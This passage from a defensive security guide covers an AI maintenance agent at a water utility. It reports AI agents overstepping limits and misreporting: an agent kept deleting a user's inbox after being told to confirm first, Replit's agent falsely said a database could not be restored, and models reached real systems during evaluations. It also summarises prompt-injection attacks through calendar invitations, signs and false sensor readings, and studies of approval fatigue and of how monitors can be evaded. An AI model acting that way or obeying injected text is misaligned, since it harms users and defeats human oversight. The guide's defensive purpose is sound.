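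The best-known attack on this role used calendar invitations. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, tested Google's Gemini assistants on their own accounts and home devices. They sent a meeting invitation with instructions hidden in its title. When the user asked about upcoming meetings, the assistant read the title, then opened the windows after the user thanked it. Other invitations made it switch on the boiler or the lights. The attack required only the victim's email address, an ordinary laptop and calendar settings that accepted the invitation.

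As a safeguard against this, Gemini let only a central model start the part that controls the home. But the part that reads the calendar passed its output, including the attacker's text, to that model. The windows then received a valid command from the right account, so better passwords or encryption on the window motors would have made no difference.

The researchers rated 14 attacks with a method adapted from a car security standard. An attack's impact is the worst of its possible financial, operational, safety and privacy harms. Its likelihood is the average of six factors, such as how much expertise the attacker needs, each scored from 0 to 3. The researchers then rated the attacks again, assuming certain defences were in place.

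| Attack on the home | Main harm | Rating | Rating with defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the windows | Burglary; someone photographing the resident | Critical | Medium |
| Switching on the boiler | Minor cost; slight effect on the home | High | Low |
| Switching the lights on or off | Minor cost; slight effect on the home | High | Low |

Nassi and colleagues say that 73 per cent of the threats rated high or worse, although their own list has 10 of 14, or 71 per cent. The lower ratings in the last column deserve more caution because they come from new scores, not from repeating the attacks. For the attack on the windows, the six likelihood scores with defences are 1, 1, 3, 0, 0 and 2. They average 1.17, and anything below 1.2 counts as "unlikely". One more point on any score would make the attack "moderately likely" and return it to a high rating.

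The researchers reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. Google added confirmations before sensitive actions, including device control, as well as filters for malicious instructions and better handling of suspicious links. It reran the original attacks and many variations, and reported that the defences held. In January 2026, however, the security company Miggo reported getting past the defences with another invitation. SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) describes a leak of private meeting details but no effect on home devices. According to Android Authority, Miggo's head of research said the attack worked despite the changes Google had made after the earlier study. Google has since blocked this attack too.

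Filters will probably keep failing occasionally in this way. A limit on the device side lasts longer because rewording the invitation does not affect it. For example, the hub that controls the windows could refuse to open them when nobody is home.

Such limits also help when the agent makes mistakes. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026) uses the hardest tasks from an existing test, which mix possible and impossible instructions for several devices. The best model in the original test succeeded on only 38 per cent of them. Newer models should do better, but controlling a home or a reservoir requires a much lower error rate.

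The same researchers worked with Home Assistant, a popular free program for running smart homes. Its built-in interface for language models gives them access only to devices that the owner exposes and excludes all administrative tasks. The researchers found this too restrictive for their experiment and used a broader interface with a chosen set of tools. The utility should prefer a restrictive interface, since its agent has no need to perform administrative tasks.

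### Devices that supply text, sound or images

An attacker can pass instructions to an AI system through a camera without hacking the camera. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) placed misleading signs in view of AI systems that guide drones and vehicles. In simulation, the signs succeeded in up to 95.5 per cent of attempts to mislead a system that tracks objects from the air, 81.8 per cent for a driving system and 72.8 per cent for a drone choosing where to land. The researchers also redirected a real robotic vehicle at least 87 per cent of the time. They used software to optimise the signs' wording and appearance, both of which affected the results. In one driving scene, a sign failed in one set of colours and worked in another.

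Telling the agent to ignore all signs would also be dangerous. If someone has hung a "Do not enter" notice on a pumping station, an agent that sends a mechanic there needs to know. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested seven models from 2025 or earlier on helpful and misleading signs. Some models ignored nearly all of them. Models that paid more attention to helpful signs also tended to obey more misleading ones.

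Their solution uses one model to report what the image contains, a second to judge whether to follow the sign or the user, and a third to make the plan. Misleading signs then succeeded at most 3.3 per cent of the time for any model tested. Six of the seven models followed at least 90 per cent of helpful signs, while the seventh followed only 38 per cent. The second step still relies on a model's judgement, which an attacker can also target.

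A simpler option for the utility is to let words in an image prompt the agent only to alert staff, never to change a setting. A prankster could still cause false alerts, which is annoying but harmless.

Sound causes similar confusion. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PromptShield Home*, filmed 17 short scenes in which a home agent had to tell real commands and emergencies from television speech, on-screen text and conversations between people. Only three called for action. Simple rules, such as reacting to a wake word or a pose, would have triggered action in all 17. The AI models mostly took no action, and every configuration missed a real fall. An agent that never acted would have scored 82 per cent on this test, so a vendor's overall accuracy figure is nearly useless here.

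Seventeen scenes are too few to rank products, and the researchers worked out what the simple rules would do rather than running actual detectors. Still, they sensibly recommend that a physical sensor detect possible falls and that the model only help to filter out false alarms. At the utility, a float switch should raise the flood alarm even if the model detects no problem in the camera image.

Injected text can also spread from one device to others. In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) controlled several simulated kitchen robots with a single call to GPT-4o-mini that contained everything the robots observed. Text aimed at one robot affected the others. Using a separate call for each robot reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, so newer models may behave differently, but the utility can easily take the same precaution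 by having the agent process each camera's images separately.

False sensor readings can mislead an agent even though numbers cannot carry written instructions. In *RIPA* (2026), an attack on robots that use a laser sensor to detect obstacles, false readings succeeded every time, even when they contradicted the robot's real surroundings. The model apparently did not compare its sensors. Ordinary software can make that comparison, and it should send the agent a warning along with the readings if, for example, the flow meter and the pressure sensor on the same pipe disagree.

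Often the agent doesn't need the picture. An older kind of image-recognition program can classify a gate as "open", "closed" or "unclear" and send the agent only that word. Burbano and colleagues note that their attack does not work on simpler systems of this kind, because these systems do not interpret language. Other visual tricks may still fool them, but at worst the agent receives the wrong one of the three words.

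### Devices that run their own model

Large models still need more computing power than most devices have. The 30-billion-parameter model that Zhang and colleagues used takes about 60 gigabytes of graphics memory, which they consider too much for an always-on home system. A camera is therefore likely to run a small model itself and send harder questions to the maker's servers.

The usual protections for a device's software also apply to its model. The device should accept a new model only if the maker has digitally signed it, and the utility should record the version. Because a signature does not show that the new model works well, staff could test each update on ten cameras for a week before the other devices receive it.

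A small model on a camera is more exposed than one on a guarded server because anyone can buy the same camera, try to extract the model and practise attacking it. When Chang and colleagues had full access to one model, their subtle changes to images misled it about 94 per cent of the time. The same approach worked at most 14 per cent of the time on another model and almost never on a third. They altered digital image files, which is easier than fooling a camera outdoors. But if the utility buys hundreds of identical cameras, a trick that works on one may work on all.

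For this reason, the model should not be able to control the rest of the camera. It can signal that a person is in view, while ordinary software controls whether the camera records. The recording stays available for staff to check.

### Limits for the utility's 2,000 devices

The devices already have their own network zone. The utility adds a device server there, which collects readings and passes on changes. The agent's tool gateway gets one new connection, to that server. The agent never contacts a device directly.

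The agent may read from all 2,000 devices, but only by querying specific ones. Live access to every camera would let an attacker see which sites are empty, so the agent normally receives readings and short answers, plus a still image when staff request one.

The device server enforces these limits on changes:

| Setting | What the agent may do | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| How often a sensor reports | Change it | Between every 5 and every 60 minutes |
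| Camera direction | Choose a view | Three preset views; back to the main one after an hour |
| Camera light | Switch it on | Ten minutes at a time |
| Locks, alarms, recording, passwords, software | Nothing | The server offers the agent no such command |

Limiting each value is not quite enough. Suppose a sensor's battery lasts ten years with hourly reports, and reporting uses nearly all of its power. Reporting every five minutes, which is within the limits, would drain the battery in ten months. An attacker who changed every sensor could drain up to 2,000 batteries, and mechanics would have to visit every site to replace them. The server therefore lets the agent speed up reporting on no more than 20 sensors at once and returns each one to hourly reports after a day. One day of frequent reports uses as much power as 12 normal days, which is a small part of the battery's ten-year life.

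Each device also needs a manual override that works without the network, the agent or the maker's servers. A switch in the device's locked cabinet restores the normal settings and makes the device ignore remote changes until someone turns the switch back. If the device still accepted remote changes, the agent could undo the mechanic's correction a minute later. Turning the switch sends an alert, because an intruder could use it too. Mechanics test the switch on their regular visits. Networked gate locks can still be opened with an ordinary key.

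The utility should first try these limits on a few spare devices. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez ran their home agent in a controlled environment with both real and fake devices.

### What European rules require

ETSI EN 303 645 is a European standard for consumer smart devices, first published in 2020. It bans universal default passwords and asks makers to accept reports of flaws, keep software updated, protect communications and design devices to cope with power and network failures. The standard is voluntary in itself, and a reservoir sensor is not a consumer product, but the utility can still require these measures in its contracts.

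The standard also calls for devices to validate the data they receive. This helps against malformed input, such as text in a number field, but the title of a malicious calendar invitation would pass because it is well-formed text.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is binding on manufacturers. It covers hardware and software whose intended or foreseeable use involves a connection to a device or network, as Heuking (2026), a law firm, explains. Only part of it applies in December 2026:

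- **Since 11 September 2026,** makers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. The first warning is due within 24 hours, according to TechInformed, and a fuller notification follows within 72. Sorena's *Reporting Obligations* notes that the duty includes products already on the market, so it could cover cameras the utility installed years ago.
- **From 11 December 2027,** makers must meet the main product requirements. Addleshaw Goddard lists security by design, technical documentation, conformity assessment and the CE mark.

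The Act can require a camera's manufacturer to report an attack, but its design rules do not yet require the manufacturer to build a safer camera. The utility should not wait for those rules before looking for safer designs in the new devices it buys.

An agent in the cloud is harder to place. The Act treats a remote service as part of a product if the manufacturer designed it, or is responsible for its design, and the product could not perform one of its functions without it. That suggests the following answers:

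| Agent | Part of the device under the Act? |
|---|---|
| The camera maker's own cloud assistant, which the camera needs in order to answer questions | Probably |
| The same assistant, running on another company's model | The assistant probably is; the model is unclear |
| The utility's maintenance agent, which another company supplies | Probably not, since the camera works without it |

The maintenance agent's software may itself be a product under the Act if the utility installs it on its own machines. A service that runs entirely on a supplier's servers may fall outside the Act. The European Commission published guidance on remote services and other questions in July 2026. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the guidance is non-binding, although the authorities enforcing the Act are expected to consult it.

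The calendar attack shows how it could be hard to tell which company is responsible. The window motor carried out a valid command, so its maker may have had no vulnerability to report. The weakness was in the assistant, which another company ran. From December 2027, products must also have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when they go on sale. It is unclear how a maker could promise this for a device with a built-in agent, because prompt injection is well known and has no complete fix. Until regulators or courts settle this, the utility's contract with each agent supplier should require the supplier to report successful injections within 24 hours, whether or not the Act does.

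## Deciding which actions a person must approve

Most of the water utility's controls described so far work without human supervision. But some decisions still need a person, because no fixed rule can determine whether a particular day is a good time to stop a dosing pump. These decisions usually have a human in the loop, meaning a person must review or approve an action before it takes effect.

Suppose the maintenance agent, which already opens work orders and adjusts sensors, has done well, so the managers also let it order spare parts, email contractors and schedule pumps to be taken out of service. To be safe, they have it request the maintenance supervisor's approval before every action, which comes to about 200 prompts a day.

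### The people around an agent

The supervisor who answers those prompts is only one of the people on whom the agent's safety depends.

| Role | At the utility | What they decide | How they can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | The agent's supplier, and the IT staff who connect its tools | What each tool can do | Leaving an action unchecked |
| Administrator | IT department | Permissions and approval rules | Making them too generous |
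| User | Anyone who gives the agent a task | What the agent should achieve | Asking for something vague |
| Approver | Maintenance supervisor | Whether an action goes ahead | Approving without reading |
| Operator | Control-room staff | How the plant runs, with or without the agent | Forgetting how to run it by hand |
| Target of deception | Anyone who reads the agent's output, such as a mechanic | Whether to believe it | Trusting a false work order |
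| Person accountable | Head of maintenance | Whether to use the agent at all | Assuming that somebody else is checking |

Several of these failures fall under the "human weak link" principle described earlier. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives the examples of a user who misunderstands a permission prompt, an administrator who sets too loose a policy, and a developer who introduces a bug into the program that enforces the policy.

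In a small organisation, one person often has several of these roles. The supervisor may give the agent a task, approve its steps and read the result. Someone who believed a false email will probably approve the action it leads to, so a different person should approve the riskiest actions.

Giving the agent more autonomy shifts these roles but doesn't remove them. If the utility dropped all 200 prompts, IT would in effect approve actions in advance when it set the permissions, and the mechanic might be the first person to notice a wrong order. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that they oversaw agents by setting limits beforehand, planning the work with the agent, watching it run and reviewing the result.

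Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among users with 750 sessions of experience. Yet the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users. Anthropic attributes this to people moving from approving each step to monitoring the agent and stepping in. That is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which would need more interruptions anyway.

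Companies can also shift responsibility to users who have little control. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) criticises OpenAI for telling users of an agent that "you're always in control", which presents them as responsible. The utility's supervisor cannot reasonably answer for a permission that IT set or a bug in the supplier's software. The head of maintenance should therefore record who is responsible for each kind of error before the agent starts its new work.

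### Setting the approval rules

The utility has already rated some of the agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. The same ratings can determine who approves what.

| Action | Impact if wrong | Likelihood of error | Can staff undo it? | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a work order | Low | Fairly high | Yes, until the mechanic starts | No approval |
| Make a sensor report more often | Low | Fairly high | Yes | No approval, within the device server's limits |
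| Order a spare part | Moderate | Moderate | Usually, by returning it | Other agents approve it, within a spending cap |
| Email a contractor | High if it leaks a site plan | Low | No | The supervisor approves it |
| Book a dosing pump out of service | High | Low | Only partly, because customers may already have drunk the water | Other agents check it, then a control-room operator approves it |
| Close a work order or unlock a gate | High | Low | Perhaps not before harm occurs | Blocked |

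Closing orders and unlocking gates stay blocked because the agent does not need to do either. Asking a person to approve these actions would only give an attacker a chance to trick that person into allowing them.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want designers or operators, rather than the agent, to decide when an action needs approval. They also want systems to hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. These rules need to be enforced outside the model. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. At the utility, the tool gateway should hold any action that needs approval until a person approves it from an account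 the agent cannot use.

An agent may also itself decide to ask for help. Microsoft lets organisations name a person whom its computer-using agents can ask for confirmation or more information. This is a useful extra safeguard, but a hijacked agent may not ask. *CURA* (2026), which presents an external monitor for computer-using agents, warns against relying on an agent to recognise and report its own failures.

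### Approval by other agents

For moderate stakes, the Australian Signals Directorate recommends approval by several agents. High-stakes actions need a person's approval as well as the agents' agreement.

The utility could have two agents check each order for a spare part. If each wrongly approved 10 per cent of bad orders, and they made their mistakes independently, only 1 per cent of bad orders would get past both. But two agents that run the same model and read the same email will tend to make the same mistakes. In the worst case, any text that fools one also fools the other, so the second agent adds no protection. The guidance also warns that a compromised agent can exploit consensus mechanisms.

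The checking agents should therefore use different models. They should see the proposed order and the utility's repair records, but not the contractor's email that prompted the order. An ordinary program is even better where the rule is exact, because it can reject a seal that does not fit the pump.

When a request goes to a person because the agents agreed on it, the prompt should probably not mention their agreement at first. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research on anchoring bias, which makes people more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. An operator who reads that two agents have already approved an outage may not look hard for a reason to refuse it.

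### What the approver needs

A prompt that says only "Update the maintenance schedule?" gives an operator nothing to judge. A better one might contain:

- **Action:** Take dosing pump 2 out of service on Tuesday from 09:00 to 13:00
- **Source of the request:** An email from outside the utility, received on Monday at 07:42
- **Pump readings:** Temperature and vibration normal all week
- **Effect:** Pump 3 would be the only dosing pump running
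- **If nobody answers:** Pump 2 stays in service

The operator can now see that a stranger's email has led to a request to stop a healthy pump. Ordinary software should fill in these details from the actual tool call and the plant's records, because a hijacked model could write a reassuring summary. The system should then carry out exactly the action shown to the operator, and any change should need a new approval. If the readings come from a source the agent cannot alter, they give the operator what *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) calls an independent basis for judgment.

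A clearer display may not help operators catch more bad requests. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of the step-by-step records that agents produce. A redesigned display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but their accuracy barely improved. The utility should therefore judge a new prompt by how many bad requests operators catch with it, rather than by whether they say they like it.

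The timing of approval also matters. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends showing people the plan before any consequential work begins, then asking again before steps that are irreversible, ambiguous or outside the usual scope. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of supervising agents on live websites, with 48 participants. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but people did not get correspondingly better at stopping such actions once they appeared. The utility would need both checks, because an email that arrives after the supervisor has approved a plan can change what the agent does under it.

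Approvers also need time and the authority to refuse. If managers judge the supervisor by the size of the repair backlog, every refusal counts against the supervisor. The software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) paid more or less attention depending on risk, task complexity, trust and time pressure, so an approver on a busy shift may not check requests carefully. An unanswered request should expire without the agent acting. That is acceptable for planned outages, and urgent faults can still reach the control room through the usual alarms.

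### How well people catch bad actions

Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone does not show carelessness, because if one action in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of actions.

Stronger evidence comes from a study that a research vendor ran for Anthropic with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew the study was evaluating them but not what it was measuring. Only 143, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command, while Anthropic's automatic checker blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

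The testers' catch rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This is approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Fatigue explains only part of the low catch rate, because testers missed about five in six even early in a session.

Anthropic published these results when it made the checker the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them. A supervisor who knows the pumps might do better, but we can't tell from the study how much better.

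Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a related experiment in which 36 people each completed six programming tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed a set of checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a hidden fault in the other two. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

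Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden faults, or 39 per cent. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5. They caught 12 of 24 hidden faults that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and nobody did the tasks without an agent, so the study cannot show how many faults people would have missed anyway. Still, the utility should not expect one visible failure to keep its supervisor alert for long.

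Yan tested whether a better permission system would help. In a simulation, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

| Permission system | People | Average prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
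| The person approves every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model decides which actions need approval | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The person sets rules in advance: allow, ask or never | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The people who set their own rules did worst. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions when asked.

The model in the second system sent all seven unrequested actions to the person for review every time, but people approved 46 per cent of them, so picking out the right actions for review was not enough to stop them all.

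Some of these approvals were reasonable. For example, 30 of the 34 people who approved every action let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers might welcome. No real money or data was at risk either. But 12 of those 34 also let it permanently delete an old work timesheet, which is harder to justify.

Supervision can also work well. In 14 of 16 tasks in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people were less likely to fall for manipulative web designs when they supervised an agent. They often stopped a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected. However, they focused on the agent's path and noticed less of the surrounding page.

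### Whether training helps

One response is to train approvers to be more careful. Organisations have tried this for years with phishing emails, which attackers disguise as legitimate ones.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, ran a randomised trial at a large healthcare organisation. Over eight months, they sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees and gave some of them training when they clicked. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* reports that this training reduced the likelihood of clicking by only 2 per cent. Recently completing the annual security course made no significant difference. Three-quarters of users spent a minute or less on the training material, and a third closed the page immediately.

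The content of the email mattered far more. 1.82 per cent of recipients clicked on a link to update their Outlook password, while 30.8 per cent clicked on one about a supposed change to the vacation policy. An attacker can choose the more effective message, and will probably do so when trying to get the utility's supervisor to approve a request.

*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025), a large reproduction of this research, reached a similar result. In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), however, the success rate of phishing fell from 8.5 to about 4.2 per cent during a year of continuous simulations with immediate feedback, though the study acknowledges that it did not fully rule out other causes. The University of Chicago's *New study reveals gaps in common types of cybersecurity training* notes that employees who completed interactive training did better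 in the large trial, but that the improvement was still insufficient. People who finish a course may be more careful to begin with.

The paper on the large trial recommends spending more effort on technical measures, such as password managers that will not fill in a password on a fake site, however convincing the email was. Similarly, the utility should train its approvers in how prompt injection works, but put more effort into blocking actions and limiting what the agent can do.

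### The arithmetic of 200 prompts

Suppose one in 1,000 of the agent's proposed actions is harmful, and the supervisor catches half of those.

- Harmful actions proposed: 200 × 1/1,000 = 0.2 a day
- Harmful actions approved: 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 a day, or one every ten days

Now suppose every harmful action is among the ten a day that nobody can reverse, such as emails to contractors. The utility stops asking for approval of the other 190, and approvers review the ten carefully enough to catch 90 per cent of the harmful ones.

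- Harmful actions approved: 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 a day, or one every 50 days

All of this improvement comes from more careful review. If the approvers still caught only half, one harmful action would get through every ten days, as before. Cutting the prompts from 200 to ten leaves time for that care, because 100 minutes of reviewing then allows ten minutes per prompt instead of 30 seconds. But the 90 per cent is a target, and none of the studies above found people coming close to it. Even 50 per cent may be too high. If the supervisor did only as well as Anthropic's testers, one harmful action would get through about every six days with all 200 prompts in place.

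The calculation also assumes that all the harmful actions are among the ten. If a quarter of them were among the other 190 and nothing stopped them, one would get through about every 15 days. Attackers could make this worse by choosing actions they know nobody reviews.

Other controls therefore have to cover the 190 actions. The agent's permissions keep it from closing orders, the spending cap limits losses on parts, and the device server restricts changes to sensors. Other agents check the parts orders, and staff can cancel a needless work order before the mechanic starts. The supervisor could also examine ten of the 190 actions, chosen at random, each afternoon. Staff should at least be able to undo any harmful action that gets past these controls.

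Measuring the real catch rate takes some work because harmful actions are rare. At 0.2 a day, 100 days would yield only about 20 cases. The utility could add fake harmful requests to the queue, as Anthropic's study did, and make sure approving one has no effect. Adding two a week would give it about 50 cases in six months.

### Approval at machine speed

Mitchell and colleagues argue that careful approval may be unrealistic because agents produce plans, tool calls and explanations faster than people can meaningfully review them, so people approve requests out of habit. They also argue that extended use of AI erodes the skills needed to supervise it. Approval could then become a formality that mainly makes the supervisor accountable for the agent's mistakes.

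Part of this argument is hard to dispute, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also acknowledge that agents can outpace human monitoring. There are three main replies.

Sending people fewer prompts gives them more time, but the experiments suggest that time alone does little to improve their decisions. Anthropic's testers did badly even before they were tired, and Yan's participants did no better with ten prompts than with 18. Larger decisions may hold people's attention better. According to Anthropic, users of Claude Code reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. However, many may have rejected a plan because they wanted a different one, so this is weak evidence that they would spot a dangerous plan.

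**Software should do most of the checking.** Anthropic's checker caught far more dangerous commands than its human testers did. The testers caught only six of the 116 that the checker missed, so combining the two would have raised the share blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

Results are worse when failures are less obvious. Almost any checker would recognise that a command to wipe a disk is dangerous, but software checking a request to stop pump 2 could not tell whether the pump needs repair without access to the plant's records. The monitor in *CURA* caught 41 per cent of agents' failures when false alarms were limited to 10 per cent, and 56 per cent when the limit was 20 per cent. The utility already knows from its pump alarms how quickly false alarms waste staff time.

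The utility could make more of its agent's actions reversible by adding delays. If the mail system holds the agent's emails for 15 minutes, for instance, staff can stop one that contains a site plan, provided a person or program notices the problem in time. Ten of the utility's 200 actions, or 5 per cent, are irreversible. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of the tool calls made through its public interface were irreversible, based on a sample of nearly a million. Its own model rated the calls, and almost half were for software engineering, where earlier versions of a file are often easy to restore.

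Anthropic concludes that requiring people to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Mitchell and colleagues want to add friction at strategic points to make people stop and think. These positions are compatible if the utility adds friction to ten actions and removes it from 190. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, although its testers missed most of the dangerous commands. This makes sense only if the reviewer knows the system and has time to examine the change. If the utility can provide neither the knowledge nor the time, it should block the action instead of asking for approval.

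### Keeping manual skills

An approver has to understand the work well enough to recognise a bad request. In 1983, Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". As Mitchell and colleagues explain it, the more an automated system does, the less prepared its operators are to step in when it fails.

An operator who has approved the agent's outage bookings for two years may forget which pumps must never be off together, and someone hired in that time may never have learned. Staff may suddenly need that knowledge, as they did when the July 2026 attacks forced some American water utilities into manual operation.

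Experience with AI agents does not seem to replace knowledge of the job. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginner programmers fixed 17 per cent of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. Their experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the utility still has good reason to put knowledge of pumps ahead of knowledge of AI when it chooses an approver.

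Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating staff, teaching them to recognise fatigue and maintaining their skills in the underlying work. At the utility, the supervisor could plan one week's outages by hand each month and compare the plan with the agent's. Operators could take turns as approver, and each could run the dosing manually once a quarter with a colleague watching. For outage requests, the operator could decide from the readings before seeing the agent's recommendation.

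This practice uses some of the time the agent saves, so managers should include it in the agent's running costs. Mitchell and colleagues did not test how much practice is enough. The utility can start with quarterly exercises and record how long each operator takes to switch to manual dosing and how accurately they hold the chlorine level. If either result gets worse, the operators need to practise more often.

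## Testing, monitoring and responding to incidents

Once a year, the water utility pays a security company to try to break into its office network. This penetration test usually produces definite findings. If the testers reach the billing server through an unpatched fault, anyone who repeats their steps will reach it too, until IT installs the patch.

Testing the maintenance agent is harder because it may ignore a malicious email one day and obey an identical one the next, so testers learn very little from a single attempt.

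### Testing an agent

| | Penetration test | Test of an agent |
|---|---|---|
| What testers attack | Software, networks and passwords | The same things, plus the text and images that the agent reads |
| Typical finding | A fault that works nearly every time | A rate, such as three successes in 100 attempts |
| Attempts per attack | A few | Many, with varied wording |
| After a failed attempt | Look for another fault | Study the agent's response and rewrite the attack |
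| When the result goes out of date | When software or settings change | Also when the model, instructions, tools or memory change |

The utility can simplify part of the test by leaving out the model. Testers send the tool gateway the requests that a completely hijacked agent might make, much as Meng and colleagues did with their 12 scripts for ceLLMate. The work-order system should refuse every request to close an order. If it closes one, the testers have found an ordinary fault that IT can fix.

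Testing the model takes longer. The testers hide instructions in emails, manuals and camera images, and rewrite them each time they fail. They should know the agent's instructions and tools, because a determined attacker may work them out. They should also give the agent ordinary tasks, since an agent that ignored all its email would resist every malicious message but be useless.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend testing an agent in a sandbox before it goes live. For the utility, this means a copy of the work-order system with invented orders, and a mail server that cannot send anything outside. The sandbox also protects other organisations. According to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in summer 2026, mostly by basic means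 such as reusing exposed credentials.

The Australian-led guidance warns that agents may behave differently during an evaluation and that small changes in wording can affect the results. Test emails should therefore look like the utility's real mail, with plausible senders and typical spelling mistakes.

A new model version should prompt a new test of an agent. So should a change to any of the seven aspects of its design that Kim and colleagues describe as affecting its security: the trustworthiness of its inputs, the sensitivity of its data, its workflow, its actions, its memory, its tools and its user interface.

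If the supplier can change the model without notice, the utility could run 20 standard attacks every night. If a change raised the attacks' success rate to 20 per cent, the chance of at least one success that night would be 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99 per cent. But if the rate rose only to 3 per cent, all 20 attacks would fail on more than half of nights. The nightly test is therefore good at detecting a sharp rise in the success rate but poor at detecting a gradual one.

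### How little a clean result proves

Suppose the testers send 100 malicious emails and none succeeds. If each had the same independent chance *p* of success, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. Setting that to 5 per cent gives the highest success rate still consistent with the test at 95 per cent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295, or about 3 per cent

An agent that obeyed 3 per cent of malicious emails would pass this test about one time in 21. If it received 500 such emails a year, it would obey about 15 of them.

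| Trials without a failure | Highest rate still consistent with the result |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

These figures assume independent trials. If testers write ten emails and send each one ten times, the 100 trials cover only ten attacks. If the wording almost entirely determines whether an attack works, those trials provide little more information than ten would, and the true success rate could be nearly 26 per cent. Testers should spend most of their effort on new attacks, with enough repeats to catch those that work only occasionally.

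The bound also applies only to attacks like the ones tested, and adaptive attackers will look for new ones.

Small tests are also poor at showing improvement. Suppose two attacks in 100 succeed against the old model and none in 100 succeeds against the new one. A new model with the same 2 per cent rate would still produce that result about 13 per cent of the time. The utility would need a much larger test before it relaxed any controls because of the new model.

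### What to log

When something does go wrong, the utility will need to reconstruct what the agent read and did. For each run, the log should contain:

- **Inputs:** who made the request, and every email, document, reading and memory note the agent received, with its source
- **Version:** the model and the instructions in use
- **Tool calls:** the exact request, the result and any change to a record
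- **Permissions:** which permission each call used, and whether the policy service allowed it
- **Approvals:** who approved an action, what the prompt showed and how long the person took

The Australian Signals Directorate also recommends recording the agent's internal reasoning and comparing its stated intentions with its behaviour. This can give investigators useful leads, but the agent's explanation is weak evidence. For example, Replit's agent wrongly told a user that he could not restore his database.

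The agent's own account also identifies it separately in the log, so the supervisor does not get the blame for the agent's mistakes.

The agent should have no write access to the logs, or an attacker could use the agent to erase evidence. The tool gateway can write the entries instead and send them immediately to a separate server that accepts new records but does not allow changes to existing ones. An alert should go off if entries stop arriving, since an attacker who cannot edit the log may try to stop new entries from being sent.

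Agent logs grow quickly because the software sends the model the whole text so far at every step. If a run has 20 steps and each adds 1,000 words, a log that records the full text each time would contain 210,000 words, although only 20,000 of them are new. An investigator could easily miss a sentence in a contractor's email that changed what the agent did.

The utility can store each piece of text once and refer to it by its digital fingerprint. Ordinary software can then look for a few specific events, such as a refused tool call, a memory note based on outside email or an unusual number of work orders. It can also compare the gateway's log with the work-order system's records. If an order appears in only one, either the logging has failed or something has bypassed the gateway.

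The guidance recommends automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. For example, after three refused calls in an hour, the maintenance agent could keep its read access but lose permission to open orders. An attacker could trigger this restriction on purpose, but staff would only have to open orders themselves for a while.

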